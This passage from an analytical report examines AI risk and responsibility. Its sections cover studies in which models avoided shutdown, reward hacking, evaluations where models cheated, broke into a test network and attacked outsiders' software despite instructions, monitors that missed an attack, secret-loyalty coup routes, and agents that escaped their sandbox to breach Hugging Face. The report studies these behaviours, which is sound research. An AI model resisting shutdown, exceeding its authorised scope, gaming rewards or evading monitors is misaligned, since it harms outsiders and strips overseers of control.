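Whether an AI would resist being switched off is the most disputed case. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that people who expect dangerous systems to resist shutdown have assumed more than they have shown. Staying switched on helps with most goals, but a system may have several goals, and respect for human wishes could be one of them. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk, but he drops it when Thorstad asks. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*,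 similarly argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't established that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity.

Thorstad also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen AI models maths problems and, partway through, told them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when they explained exactly how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence for catastrophe, since nobody was at risk of harm and most of the resistance came from one model.

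He is right about that. But the experiment is also weak evidence for the checkpoint, because we can infer little about a far more capable model whose goals have gone wrong from one that stops when the instructions are clear. Thorstad criticises the arguments that shutdown would be difficult, but doesn't claim to have proved that it would be easy.

### Before anyone builds one

Swoboda and colleagues find the decision whether to build a superintelligence more promising, because people would face it before a superintelligence existed to outwit them. But this would work only if people cooperated, and Cappelen and colleagues explain why that is hard. Whoever builds the most capable system may collect enormous rewards, while everyone shares the risk, and a company that stops can't make its rivals stop. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future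 of Life Institute requested in 2023, and they infer that laboratories probably won't act responsibly when more is at stake.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The paper states his affiliation and has since appeared as a peer-reviewed article. Readers should know that his employer set the test the laboratories failed, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. Some laboratories may have refused because they thought this particular pause was a bad idea, so their refusal is weaker evidence of what they would do if they all agreed that a machine was about to become dangerous.

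Reaching that agreement is the other difficulty. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people might create his doomsday computer inadvertently. Swoboda and colleagues give reasons to take this seriously. Large models have developed abilities that their developers didn't predict, and the tools for looking inside a model can suggest plausible but wrong explanations. Pinker could reply that engineers test machines before relying on them, but tests reveal only what somebody thought to look for. To follow his advice, a laboratory would need tests that distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one before training is finished, and people can't devise those by studying only the laboratory's staff.

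## What risks come from the capabilities themselves?

Anyone testing an advanced model first has to decide what could go wrong with it. In July 2026 a model attacked outsiders during a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AISI concluded harm can come from deliberate misuse, but also from capable agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorised scope". Unintended action could cause harm in at least four ways, and in each, a different fact about the operator is unnecessary to explain the harm.

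### Badly specified goals

Developers often train a model by scoring its attempts, and they can only score what they can measure. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The aim was to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

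The hospital's discharge letters could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the developer rewards the model for every letter that a doctor signs unchanged. Doctors tend to stop and query a doubtful scan result, so a letter that leaves the result out will score better than one that includes it. The letters could get worse for patients while the score went up. A more capable model can find more ways of raising the score, just as only a program that steered well could have found the lagoon. Some of those ways will be bad for patients, so greater capability makes this failure more likely.

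The doctors' good intentions don't prevent this, because the score didn't measure those intentions. Their habits still matter, since a doctor who compares each letter with the patient's records will notice the missing scan.

Current models sometimes break rules to reach a goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. AISI defined cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

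### Subgoals that help with almost any goal

The chess robot that protects its plug illustrates a more general argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that systems with very different goals would share the robot's subgoals, and would also tend to improve themselves and protect their goals from change. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this **instrumental convergence** and combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If both claims are right, we can't infer that a very intelligent machine will have decent aims, or that a machine with a harmless aim will pursue it harmlessly.

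A system with more money and computers could still carry out every plan it can carry out now. So however we score the plans, its best plan with the extra resources scores at least as well as its best plan without them. This is true whether the goal is winning at chess or curing cancer, so the operator's choice of goal makes little difference to the argument about resources.

The mathematics shows that resources are useful for many goals, but not that a system will seize them. Doing "at least as well" with more resources can mean doing no better. A system that only has to book a table for two, for example, gains almost nothing from a second computer. Acquiring resources also takes effort, and a penalty for theft could keep the system from stealing a computer, as the penalty for injury restrained the chess robot.

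Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the worry into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works in the world (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
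4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The figures are one philosopher's judgements. The argument also involves people, since step 2 concerns their incentives and step 3 depends on what looks attractive to them. Carlsmith assumes only that deployers want what a capable system can do for them and can't easily tell a safe one from a dangerous one. He doesn't assume that they are malicious or unusually careless.

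### Routes nobody thought of

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had planted a way into its earlier test networks, but not into this one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI saying the models identified attack paths "that we did not intentionally place". The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

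AISI had asked for these break-ins, so they show the models' capabilities but not whether the models would break in unasked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons to interpret the results cautiously: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

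The result is still relevant to unrequested harm, because an operator who tries to forbid every bad route can only list the ones she has thought of. AISI's staff were experts and meant well, but they still missed some routes. So this danger doesn't depend on the operator's motives, and more expertise only partly removes it. The kind of rule she writes matters more, because a rule that permits only listed actions also blocks routes she never imagined, provided the system follows it.

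### Speed and scale

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word long. The count can include the same text many times, because a model rereads its earlier work. But a supervisor who had to check only 1% of the tokens would still have about 550,000 words to read, which at 250 words a minute would take 37 hours, more than twice as long as the run.

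Even a conscientious supervisor would therefore fall behind. Her earlier decisions are still part of the cause, because she chose how many copies to start and whether they had to stop and wait for her. This mechanism depends on the operator more than the other three do.

She could have another program monitor the AI, but that program might miss an attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the company's own monitoring program would probably have missed an attack by its model Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning presented the attack as acceptable.

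### Agents and tools

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) distinguishes the tools that could destroy civilisation from the agents who might use them. A tool such as an engineered virus causes a catastrophe only when an agent uses it, "through error or terror". Torres thought scholars had studied the tools and neglected the agents. In an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres compared this to assessing the danger from a gunman by examining only the gun. We would also want to know the gunman's motives, how stable he was and what might make him shoot.

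The same article names superintelligence as one of the agents, although it would presumably also be a tool that some company had built and was using, say, to design medicines. A gun can kill but can't select a target, so we have to study its holder separately. A superintelligence could do both. Even if the company regarded it as equipment, it would be more like an opponent to anyone standing in the way of its plan. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres, 2016) allows for "one or two exceptions" to the rule that tools cause global disasters only when agents wield them, and a superintelligence looks like a good candidate.

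Torres's advice about the gunman applies to an AI agent even if the agent has no mind. We should find out what it tends to do and what might set it off. We should also study the company. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later proposed combining this approach with Luke Kemp's work on "Agents of Doom", which is about who would be most responsible for a catastrophe. In the gunman comparison, this means also considering the people who made the gun.

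A system built only to recommend plans, as a safety measure, may not stay limited to that role. A forum post called *Tools want to become agents* explains why. Suppose a manager asks such a system for the best way to reach a goal with the resources she controls. Those resources include the system itself, which may be better at the work than any of her staff, so the best plan may well be to let the system do the work. Despite the post's title, this doesn't require the system to want freedom. The manager can refuse, but she would then have to accept a worse plan.

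### Changing only the model

The dog-bite test from the beginning imagined a different person in charge of the same system. AISI instead put different models into the same situations. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used an automated process to write 100 scenarios in which a model had to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise. The instructions named the networks the model was allowed to attack. In most scenarios, the model started with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and someone appeared to have left the internet connected by accident.

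AISI tested how often a model would carry out a **supply-chain attack**, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. In these scenarios, the software belonged to outsiders who had no part in the exercise. Everything in the scenarios was simulated, and another AI model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, produced the responses of the network and the people on it. AISI ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns.

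According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol got as far as the last stage of such an attack in 6.3% of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never reached that stage. Such a wide gap over hundreds of runs is unlikely to be due to chance. The operator doesn't explain it either, because the tasks, instructions and apparent internet access came from the same scenarios.

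The rates themselves need more careful interpretation, because AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity and designed the scenarios to bring the behaviour out. But some runs ended when the model might still have got further, so the true rates in these scenarios could be higher.

The main difficulty is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. It sometimes gave this as its reason for going ahead, and Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may account for some of the difference between the models. Only some of the flaws Astra pointed out in the simulation were real. It once dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had miscounted it as 63. Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

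In November, Järviniemi and colleagues published results from the same scenarios for eight models, with slightly different figures for Astra and Sol.

| Model | Developer | Runs reaching the last stage of an attack | Runs in which the model stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | under 10% |
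| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | under 10% |

Suspicion of a simulation can't fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 attacked most often and rarely called its results fabricated. Capability doesn't fully explain them either, since Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are newer than Mythos 5 and hardly ever attacked. Those two models may be better behaved, or they may have been better at noticing that AISI was testing their behaviour. AISI can't tell which.

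The models also held back for different reasons. When Astra, Sol and the newer Anthropic models stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly described it as harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's perfect record may therefore be due more to inability than to restraint. A harmful tendency can go unnoticed in a weak model and become visible only in a stronger model that shares it and has the skill to act on it. The risk therefore depends on both the capability and the tendency.

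These figures also do not show how the models compare on every kind of work. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because AISI chose hard tasks on which earlier attempts had failed.

### Changing only the instructions

AISI also tested the same model with different operator instructions, using the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing. With the ordinary instructions, Astra reached the last stage of an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. That is a large effect for one sentence, but an operator would still find the remaining rate too high.

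In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. Automatic replies are standard in such tests, but people chose to use them, and a person reading the request could have refused it.

### When causes multiply

It is natural to ask how much of the harm comes from the machine and how much from the people. A simple formula shows why there may be no answer:

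expected incidents = number of runs × rate of attempted attacks × share of runs exposed to real systems

Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times on hard cybersecurity tasks. I use the rates from AISI's simulation and assume they would carry over to real work. I invented the shares of runs exposed to real systems.

| Share of runs exposed | GPT-5.6 Sol (6.3%) | GPT-6 Astra (29.2%) |
|---|---|---|
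| 1% | 0.63 incidents | 2.92 incidents |
| 10% | 6.3 incidents | 29.2 incidents |

If the company moves from Sol at 1% exposure to Astra at 10% exposure, the expected number of incidents rises from 0.63 to 29.2, an increase of 28.57. If we change the model first, the new model adds 2.29 incidents, or 8% of the increase, and the wider exposure adds the other 26.28. If we change the exposure first, the wider exposure adds 5.67 incidents and the new model adds 22.9, or 80% of the increase.

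More data wouldn't settle the matter, because both calculations use the same numbers, just as measuring a field more precisely wouldn't show how much of its area is due to its length. We could average the two orders and say 44%, but that would be a convention and would tell us nothing new about the incidents.

A company that used Astra with 10% exposure could avoid about 26 of the 29 incidents by cutting exposure to 1%, or about 23 by going back to Sol. Eliminating exposure would prevent all of them, as would using a model that never attempted an attack. So it can be true both that the incidents would not have happened without the model and that they would not have happened without the open connection.

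### Trained is not the same as chosen

Johnson and Verdicchio object that a machine's goals lead back to its designers. Their objection also applies to a model's tendencies, since people trained the model, but those people may not have chosen the tendencies. Training can strengthen habits that nobody was trying to produce, just as breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them trouble breathing, which no breeder wanted.

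Something like this may have happened with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the moment in July when the model was about to attack a stranger's software project. They added facts to its notes indicating that the stranger was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With sixteen of these facts added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when left to continue the task, it still attacked in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

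Presumably no one wanted a model that gives the right answer about harm and then carries on regardless. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion helped finish the task. They admit that their evidence is indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

The reply has a limit, though. A developer who finds a dangerous tendency in a model and releases the model anyway can't claim ignorance, and neither can one who has read about ROME. Such tendencies are also hard to rule out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in every setting.

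### Intelligence and physical power

The other objection is that arguments about dangerous capabilities overestimate what intelligence alone can do, since somebody or something has to carry out even the cleverest plan. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mueller (2025) rejects the assumption that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited power over the physical world. Malone, in an article about Mueller's paper, says that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own.

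Mueller is right that intelligence alone doesn't give an agent power. A brilliant prisoner may still be unable to open the cell door. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that AGI may be the wrong concept for identifying the most dangerous systems. It proposes assessing a system's capacity to exert influence instead, because what an agent can achieve also depends on the other agents around it.

The objection is strongest against step 5 of Carlsmith's argument, in which humanity permanently loses power. Machines would need to control much of the physical world, or the people who run it, and Carlsmith puts the probability of that step at only 40%. Smaller harms require much less control. An agent without a body can damage a hospital's records or empty a bank account, and it may be able to get physical tasks done by paying or deceiving people. Limits on physical power are a good reason to doubt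 that a clever machine could do anything it liked, but it could still do serious harm.

In AISI's supply-chain scenarios, practical barriers were the main reason given in Mythos 5's explanations of its failed attacks, which suggests that ordinary security measures are worth having. But barriers that stop current models may not stop the next ones. Zero Energy's defences kept GPT-5.6 Sol out every time, but failed against GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed.

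## What if the system does exactly what its deployer wants?

AISI asked GPT-6 Astra to break into Zero Energy, and the model obeyed. Somebody with worse motives could give a similar order against a real company. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024; reprinted in full in the Oman Observer, 2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that people should worry more about who controls AI than about machines with aims of their own. He writes that any technology can serve good or bad ends, so what matters is who controls it, what they want and which regulations bind them. His example is the car that somebody used as a weapon at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. He thinks no amount of safety research would have prevented that attack.

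Acemoglu expects the reply that AGI would be different, because no guardrail could hold a superintelligence whose aims conflicted with ours. He answers with a thought experiment, in which he assumes that no AI system acts for itself until somebody invents AGI. One year before that, the systems are already extremely capable, but they are still controlled by people, whom he calls Corporation X. If Corporation X wants to destroy democracy, it can, so the harm people expect from AGI could happen before AGI exists. Corporation X might also destroy democracy by accident, by enriching its shareholders until the country became too unequal for democracy to work. Acemoglu doesn't think a rival company would help, since competition could make both of them more ruthless.

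This argument shows that one danger could come first, but it doesn't rule out the other. A country that survived Corporation X would still have to get through T. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a blog post replying to an earlier article by Acemoglu, compares this kind of argument to dismissing future famines because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires.

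The thought experiment also assumes that systems will start acting for themselves at the same time as they become able to make their owners all-powerful. Acemoglu says that if systems start acting for themselves before AGI, that day counts as T. By this rule T may already have passed, since ROME mined cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to. But ROME wasn't powerful enough for anyone to enslave a country with it. Systems can apparently start going beyond their instructions long before they can give their owners that much power, so people may have to deal with both dangers at once.

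### Is a technology neutral?

Technology affects how much harm people can do, even though they can use almost anything for good or ill. Someone can commit murder with a pillow, and a museum can display a tank. But the attacker who drove a car into a crowd in Charlottesville could have done much less damage on a bicycle, with the same motives. Design matters too, because a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians is a poor weapon unless the driver can switch the brake off.

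Acemoglu doesn't seem to believe in strict neutrality. In *Will We Squander the AI Opportunity?*, Acemoglu (2025) writes that AI could complement human abilities but is developing in a different direction. In August 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that he had spent almost two decades pressing for technology that complements people. There would be little point in redirecting AI if every design suited every purpose equally well. In another article, Acemoglu describes a risk that AI will weaken people's ability to learn, share knowledge and find meaning in what they do. That could happen even if the AI's owner meant well.

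*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses a better picture from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People therefore make two choices, first to invent the technology and then to adopt it, and those who want to adopt it may pay others to invent it. Even the most ambitious ruler can't use a technology that nobody has invented yet.

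### Rulers who need no helpers

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Even the 1967 coup in Dahomey, which deposed the president with only sixty troops, depended on those troops being willing to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems able to replace these people would remove one of the oldest checks on power. They describe three ways this could help someone seize a country.

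The first is open loyalty to a leader. Suppose an army buys robots to replace its soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. When the head of state orders an illegal attack on the legislature, some of the robots may obey. Human soldiers might have obeyed too, but the head of state would have had to worry that they would refuse.

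A **secret loyalty** is harder to notice. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to build a next generation that appears to serve everyone but really serves him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment. Davidson and colleagues admit that it would be very difficult to do this secretly to a prominent system today, because it would take a lot of technical work. But fewer people will be in a position to notice once AI systems do that work.

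The remaining route is exclusive access to the best systems, which could work even if the army never bought a robot. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of its AI. The range is wide, and the assumption about efficiency is a guess. But even a million copies working at expert level without rest would greatly help someone planning to hack an army's robots or to design and build weapons in secret.

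The danger depends on how much better the plotter's AI systems are than everyone else's. If the legislature, the courts and rival companies had equally good systems, they could keep one another in check. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to widen once AI automates AI research. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after full automation as three years bring at recent rates. In that case, a company four months behind would be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

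### Safeguards and doubts

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Armies should buy AI from several independent developers, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Companies should also let outside auditors examine their models and training data. In one experiment they cite, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while the teams that could see its training data found it. Security measures have to work against the company's own senior executives, who are best able to get around them.

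Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader could remove some of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They think the safeguards would still help, because many people who might take an easy opportunity would never work to create one. Removing a safeguard would also alert others who had an interest in keeping it.

There are good reasons to doubt the scenario. All three routes need AI far more capable than anything available when the report came out, and two of them need governments to install it in their most sensitive institutions. The generals and officials who would have to approve the AI are among the people it would replace, and they understand the risk of a coup. Davidson and colleagues reply that fear of a foreign rival could make them hurry, and that a plotter might need to control only part of the army.

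It is also unclear whether one company will pull so far ahead. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that, in a dataset of the most expensive AI models, four groups trained all the models from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty groups have trained the models since. They still expect rising costs, faster progress or a government takeover of the industry to reduce the number of leading developers. They make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, so the report shows how a coup could happen but not that one is likely.

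Acemoglu doubts that AI will change the economy so quickly. According to Fortune (2026), he estimated in June 2026 that companies would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. If he is right, Corporation X and armies without soldiers are both a long way off.

Such a coup, like the misuse of the medicine-designing program, would depend on both a person's intent and a machine's capabilities. Following the humans, as Johnson and Verdicchio advise, would identify the right person. But his ambition is nothing new, and to know when it had become more dangerous, somebody would have to find out whether the machines can do the soldiers' jobs.

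### Why obedience is not enough

Much technical work on AI safety aims at **alignment**, in the narrow sense of a system trying to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that this also makes a powerful system more useful to a malicious user. Someone trying to set up a dictatorship, for example, could not use a system that ignored instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an aligned AGI might take power for whoever was in charge of it, just as a misaligned one might take power for itself.

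An invented example shows how the risk of disobedience relates to the risk of bad commanders. Suppose 5% of the people who might command a system would use it to do something terrible, and a system that disobeys always does something terrible by itself, which is surely too pessimistic. If the system obeys with a probability of 80%, the chance of disaster is 20% from disobedience plus 4% from bad commanders (80% of 5%), or 24% in total. If engineers raise the probability of obedience to 99%, disobedience contributes 1% and bad commanders 4.95%, or about 6% in total. Everyone is much safer, but the risk from bad commanders has risen slightly and now makes up more than four-fifths of what remains. Even perfect obedience would leave a 5% chance of disaster, all of it from bad commanders.

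The trade-off isn't inevitable, because designers could align a system with something other than its user's wishes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches could in principle reduce one risk without increasing the other, although they believe many current techniques make catastrophic misuse easier. Requiring AI to follow the law is one attempt at this. The machine would sometimes have to refuse its commander, even when he insists that an order is legal. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may also disagree about what the law is. According to Davidson and colleagues, today's military systems only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for making sure the law is followed.

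A military robot could refuse an order without resisting human control, though people who fear loss of control may not like the idea of robots that disobey. A soldier who puts down his rifle has disobeyed without seizing power, and a system could likewise decline to attack the legislature and still let people switch it off. This helps only if the person who gave the order can't then retrain the system alone, so the proposal to divide control among several people matters as much as the training.

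### Harm without a villain

A system can cause harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticise discussions of misuse and accidents for covering only the last step before the harm. They ask how a technology changes the situation in which everyone makes decisions, and call the resulting dangers **structural risks**. Railways before the First World War, for example, worked as intended and were not misused, but some historians think they helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

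AI could have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. A country feels safe from a first strike as long as its enemy can't find all its missiles and submarines. If AI made them easier to track, even a country that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might involve no AI systems.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare cases of structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which skier triggered the slide. They argue that changing one person's behaviour in such cases barely affects the risk.

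Their example of pressure on developers is less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone although it had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have done the same. But these engineers made the decision, and the company created part of the pressure, so an account that mentioned only incentives would understate their responsibility.

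### How reasonable decisions could add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious structural argument. It begins with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do, however imperfectly. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The rest is that these institutions can't work without people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to employ people and also please them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that ruins its people loses what it needs to function.

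AI could weaken this dependence one decision at a time. Suppose a hospital lets a model write its discharge letters, then plan its rotas, then choose its suppliers. Each change saves money, and patients do no worse. As in Critch and Russell's story of automated companies, competition would push other hospitals, banks and shops to do the same, though none of them is trying to take power from anyone.

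AI systems that each do what their deployers want can together make a government less dependent on its workers. Imagine a government that raises 60 of every 100 pounds from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon leave it short of money, so it has to listen to workers. If wages later supply only 5 of every 100 pounds, and taxes on AI companies supply most of the rest, the government could ignore the same strike because it would lose little revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and be less accountable to them.

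Governments could tax the AI companies and share out the money. That would keep people fed, but they would then depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to fix another often just moves the problem. In their milder scenario, people remain rich but lose most of their influence. Their worst scenario ends much like Critch and Russell's story, with AI-run businesses outbidding people for land and energy. This can happen even if every system does what its owner asked, so aligning each system separately won't prevent it.

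Power could pass to the owners of obedient systems rather than to the systems themselves, which would bring back Corporation X. But an owner isn't in charge in any useful sense if she can't follow what her systems are doing and would lose her business by overruling them.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He objects that every feedback loop in their account makes things worse, whereas real people notice what is happening to them and organise. He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the film and television writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

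It is fair to criticise the story as too smooth. But a strike works by withholding labour that somebody needs, so it gets weaker as the process goes on. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also thinks that conflict over AI may cause some of the worst disruption.

Others expect laws and institutions to protect people even after their labour has lost its value. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) responds with a mathematical model of bargaining, in which the gains from trading with people disappear as an AI system stops needing them. Bargaining protects people only while the system's dependence on them and the cost of fighting them together exceed the share of resources they need. After that point, laws would protect people only if something other than people's bargaining power enforced those laws. The result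 applies to AI that doesn't care about people, so it is a weaker argument against systems that do.

City dwellers depend completely on sewers, but this doesn't give the water company political power over them. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that depending on automated systems need not disempower anyone. People would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. They might not notice at once, because officials could keep their formal authority after their decisions had stopped making a difference.

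### What naming the deployer achieves

In the hospital example, the manager is clearly the deployer, but it is hard to say what she did wrong. Blaming her would be unfair and do very little good, since her successor would probably buy the rota software if she resigned over it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single agent causing it.

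*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the same loss of influence may not require competition, since a single system whose goal was people's welfare could rationally bring it about. For example, a system might run a hospital better than any manager and judge its success by patients' health. Some patients would do worse whenever the staff overruled it, so it would have a reason to make overruling it rare. The deployer would get the healthy patients she asked for, but the goal she set would be at fault because it put almost no value on the staff's ability to say no.

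Still, "nobody in particular" isn't always the right answer. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits, and a company that lobbies against a rule is easy to identify. Legislatures and regulators can also bind all the competitors at once, which no hospital manager can do. Acemoglu's call for stronger institutions therefore fits this case better than his remark about who controls the technology. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, those institutions will be easiest to build while governments still need their citizens.

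Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change as it happens, for instance by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Individual companies would presumably have to supply the figures, and somebody would have to combine them, because any one company's figure might not look alarming by itself.

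## Who did what in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

The AI agent incidents of 2026 are easier to date and attribute than a slow loss of influence, because the agents left written reasoning behind and outside investigators read some of it. The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but it admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and enter other organisations' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's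 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. In November, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%. It summarises an investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to study the agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards. So the evidence about the agents is partly independent, but the evidence about OpenAI's staff comes mostly from OpenAI.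 *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that the METR and Redwood investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the data, and that those agents sometimes missed evidence or got things wrong.

### What people did

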